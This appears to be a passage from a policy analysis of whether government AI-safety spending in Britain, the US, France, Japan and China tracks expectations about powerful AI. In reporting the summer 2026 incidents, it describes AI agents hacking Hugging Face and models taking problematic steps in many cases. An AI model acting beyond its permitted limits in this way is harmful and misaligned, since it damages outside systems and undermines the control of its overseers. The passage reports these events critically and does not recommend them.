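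CAISI's proposed increase is mostly for rapid tests, France's new programme is for evaluation, and Japan has added frontier testing and cybersecurity to its institute's work. Chinese standards bodies are focusing on AI agents and near-term threats. This focus on testing and near-term security is the most consistent pattern across the five countries, and it is what we would expect from governments that think powerful AI is coming soon.

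There is much less evidence that the governments moved money away from slow research. Britain may not repeat its alignment grants, but ARIA's budget more than doubles by 2030. France is continuing its six-year AI programme. The White House wants deep cuts at NSF, but these would affect many fields unrelated to AI timelines. Most of the five governments also had little slow alignment research to cut.

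In one of the smaller items in the British package, HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. Britain can have been spending at most about that much each year on the Alignment Project, so the government could evidently have afforded to keep alignment grants going.

The shift towards testing and defence could also be a response to recent cyberattacks, so the mix of spending is better evidence of which dangers governments have in mind than of how soon they expect powerful AI.

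### A funded institute can shorten its government's timelines

Spending can also change beliefs. A government that pays for an institute to test AI gets regular evidence about how fast AI is improving. If the tests show rapid progress, its officials will expect powerful AI sooner than officials elsewhere. Spending would then be correlated with short timelines even if beliefs had never affected the budget.

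Britain fits this account well. It began funding a taskforce in April 2023. By December 2025, the institute that grew out of the taskforce was publishing measurements of how fast AI was improving, and it soon had to revise its estimates upwards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute's evidence was the basis for Prime Minister Burnham's warning to MPs on November 30, 2026, more than three years after the funding began.

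The institute also has unusually direct access to the prime minister. In December 2025, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's work also reaches Parliament. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords challenges the government, which funds the institute, by quoting its warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control."

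The British institute has some reason to stress the dangers of AI, because its budget depends on ministers worrying about them, but there is little sign that this distorted its figures. METR, measuring separately, found similar results, and the institute's directors emphasized their uncertainty to Burnham.

Reverse causation can't explain everything either, because the institute publishes much of its evidence for any government to read. Japan rewrote its AI plan after Mythos came out, although it was still only planning its own facility for testing frontier models that April. A domestic institute probably matters most for getting a prime minister's attention and for seeing models before their release.

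Once both effects exist, they can reinforce each other. The £120 million will pay for more tests, which may find faster progress and so lead to more funding. A government without a serious institute can go for years with little evidence about AI progress and little reason to look for any.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The best alternative explanation for the October money is the series of AI security incidents that summer. In July a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

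The timing and content of the British package are consistent with a response to the hack. The Treasury announced it three months after the hack, with £130 million for the National Cyber Shield and a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The new National Agentic Security Unit is the kind of body a government might set up after seeing agents act outside their intended limits. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July, according to The Straits Times.

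But the incidents don't explain the largest item, the £165 million for biosecurity, since they involved computer systems and not pathogens. Their effect on spending is also hard to separate from the effect of timelines. An AI agent that carries out a long attack frightens ministers, but it is also evidence that AI has become more capable, so some officials would reasonably have shortened their timelines.

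The incidents did little for alignment research because almost nobody used them to ask for it. Within two weeks in September:

- More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.
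- Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI, and asked for limits on companies.
- Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI researchers asked governments to watch automated AI research more closely and find ways to pause it.

These are sensible requests, and some may do more for safety than grants would. But the groups talked mostly about controlling companies and said very little about paying for alignment research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, had asked Congress in April for more money for CAISI and for work on interpretability, but after the incidents it asked the Senate for rules.

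### Other reasons for the differences

Britain probably leads the other countries mainly because people there built institutions early. Sunak backed the taskforce strongly in 2023, and its leaders recruited fast. According to the Centre for Future Generations, within 81 days it had published a progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. The institute that grew out of it survived a change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in 2026. When the Treasury wanted to spend more on AI safety in 2026, the institute was an obvious recipient, whereas France's INESIA cannot sign contracts in its own name.

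This explanation doesn't rule out an effect of timelines, because the founders may have acted on their own expectations about AI. If a few well-placed people in 2023 expected AGI soon, their belief could have shaped British spending for years while most ministers had no view. An account of that spending should include their belief without attributing it to the government.

Having frontier companies at home isn't enough to make a government spend heavily on testing their models. The United States has most of the leading Western developers and spends very little on testing them. For Britain, the attraction is access to foreign models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, point out that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos. They argue that such access helps national security and growth,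 and count more than 12,500 people in the British industry that checks AI systems.

That access isn't guaranteed. AJ Bell cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A government might respond by making the institute bigger and more useful, so that companies want to work with it. The government would then be spending more on safety to protect its influence, regardless of when it expects powerful AI.

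Some people also work for both AI companies and public bodies. In a letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay at ARIA. People like Clifford can bring a developer's expectations into government but may make ministers more suspicious of those expectations.

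Tight budgets explain the timing of some decisions, but not why the amounts are so small. Britain promised level funding in 2023 and kept to it until October 2026, and CAISI can't grow under a stopgap budget. But CAISI's $15 million is about 0.0002% of federal spending, and any of the five governments could pay for a hundred good alignment grants without noticeably affecting its deficit.

Rivalry between states better explains why such a low share of AI money goes to safety. France wants a European frontier developer, China needs to replace foreign chips, and the White House wants American companies to stay ahead. Yet Britain also wants its own AI industry, and Narayan defended the October package partly by arguing that Britain can't rely entirely on foreign technology. Britain still spends several times as much as France on safety relative to the size of its economy, so wanting to compete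 evidently doesn't stop a government from funding safety.

Public opinion probably affects how visible the spending is. A new institute or cyber shield gives ministers something to announce, and funding testing may be an easier way to answer worried MPs than passing the ban they want. But no comparable survey covers voters in all five countries, so it is unclear whether spending matches public concern. Public opinion would have to influence spending differently in China, where voters can't remove the leadership.

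### Cases where belief and money are easier to date

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving is a useful comparison because it gives shorter timelines as a reason for spending more. The head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that their own timelines have shortened, mainly because of rapid AI progress, AI agents that write code and the growth of AI companies' revenue. Over the same period, commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026.

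Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations, and a grant now usually needs only one approval beyond the person who proposes it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, while France took almost 20 months to launch its evaluation programme. Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, but kept other teams that hedge across different possible arrival dates.

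Above all, Coefficient Giving put much more money into alignment research. Besides Resolution, it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even when they can't be trusted. Earlier funding for Redwood had already proved useful when OpenAI turned to it for help after the July hack (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving increased funding for both research and testing, which is evidence against the idea that short timelines naturally push funders out of research and into testing.

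Even here, shorter timelines may not be the main cause. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026, almost as fast as its AI grants. It is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. Some of the growth in its AI grants would probably have happened even if nobody's timelines had changed.

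The comparison only partly applies to governments. A foundation with a few very rich donors can act on its staff's forecast within weeks, but a ministry has to persuade a treasury, a legislature and eventually voters, most of whom haven't changed their minds about AI timelines. It also can't easily stop funding something that turns out badly, because it has to defend the decision in public.

Asteroid detection is a closer match for how governments work. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Although the law set a clear target, a deadline and a responsible agency, Congress didn't provide enough money for the search, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

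Asteroids are much easier to plan for than powerful AI. Once astronomers find one, they can usually calculate its path for decades ahead, and large impacts are so rare that a late survey still leaves time to act. With AI, the companies that governments rely on for evidence are also competing to build more capable systems, which brings powerful AI closer. Identifying a danger from AI also doesn't provide a way to prevent it.
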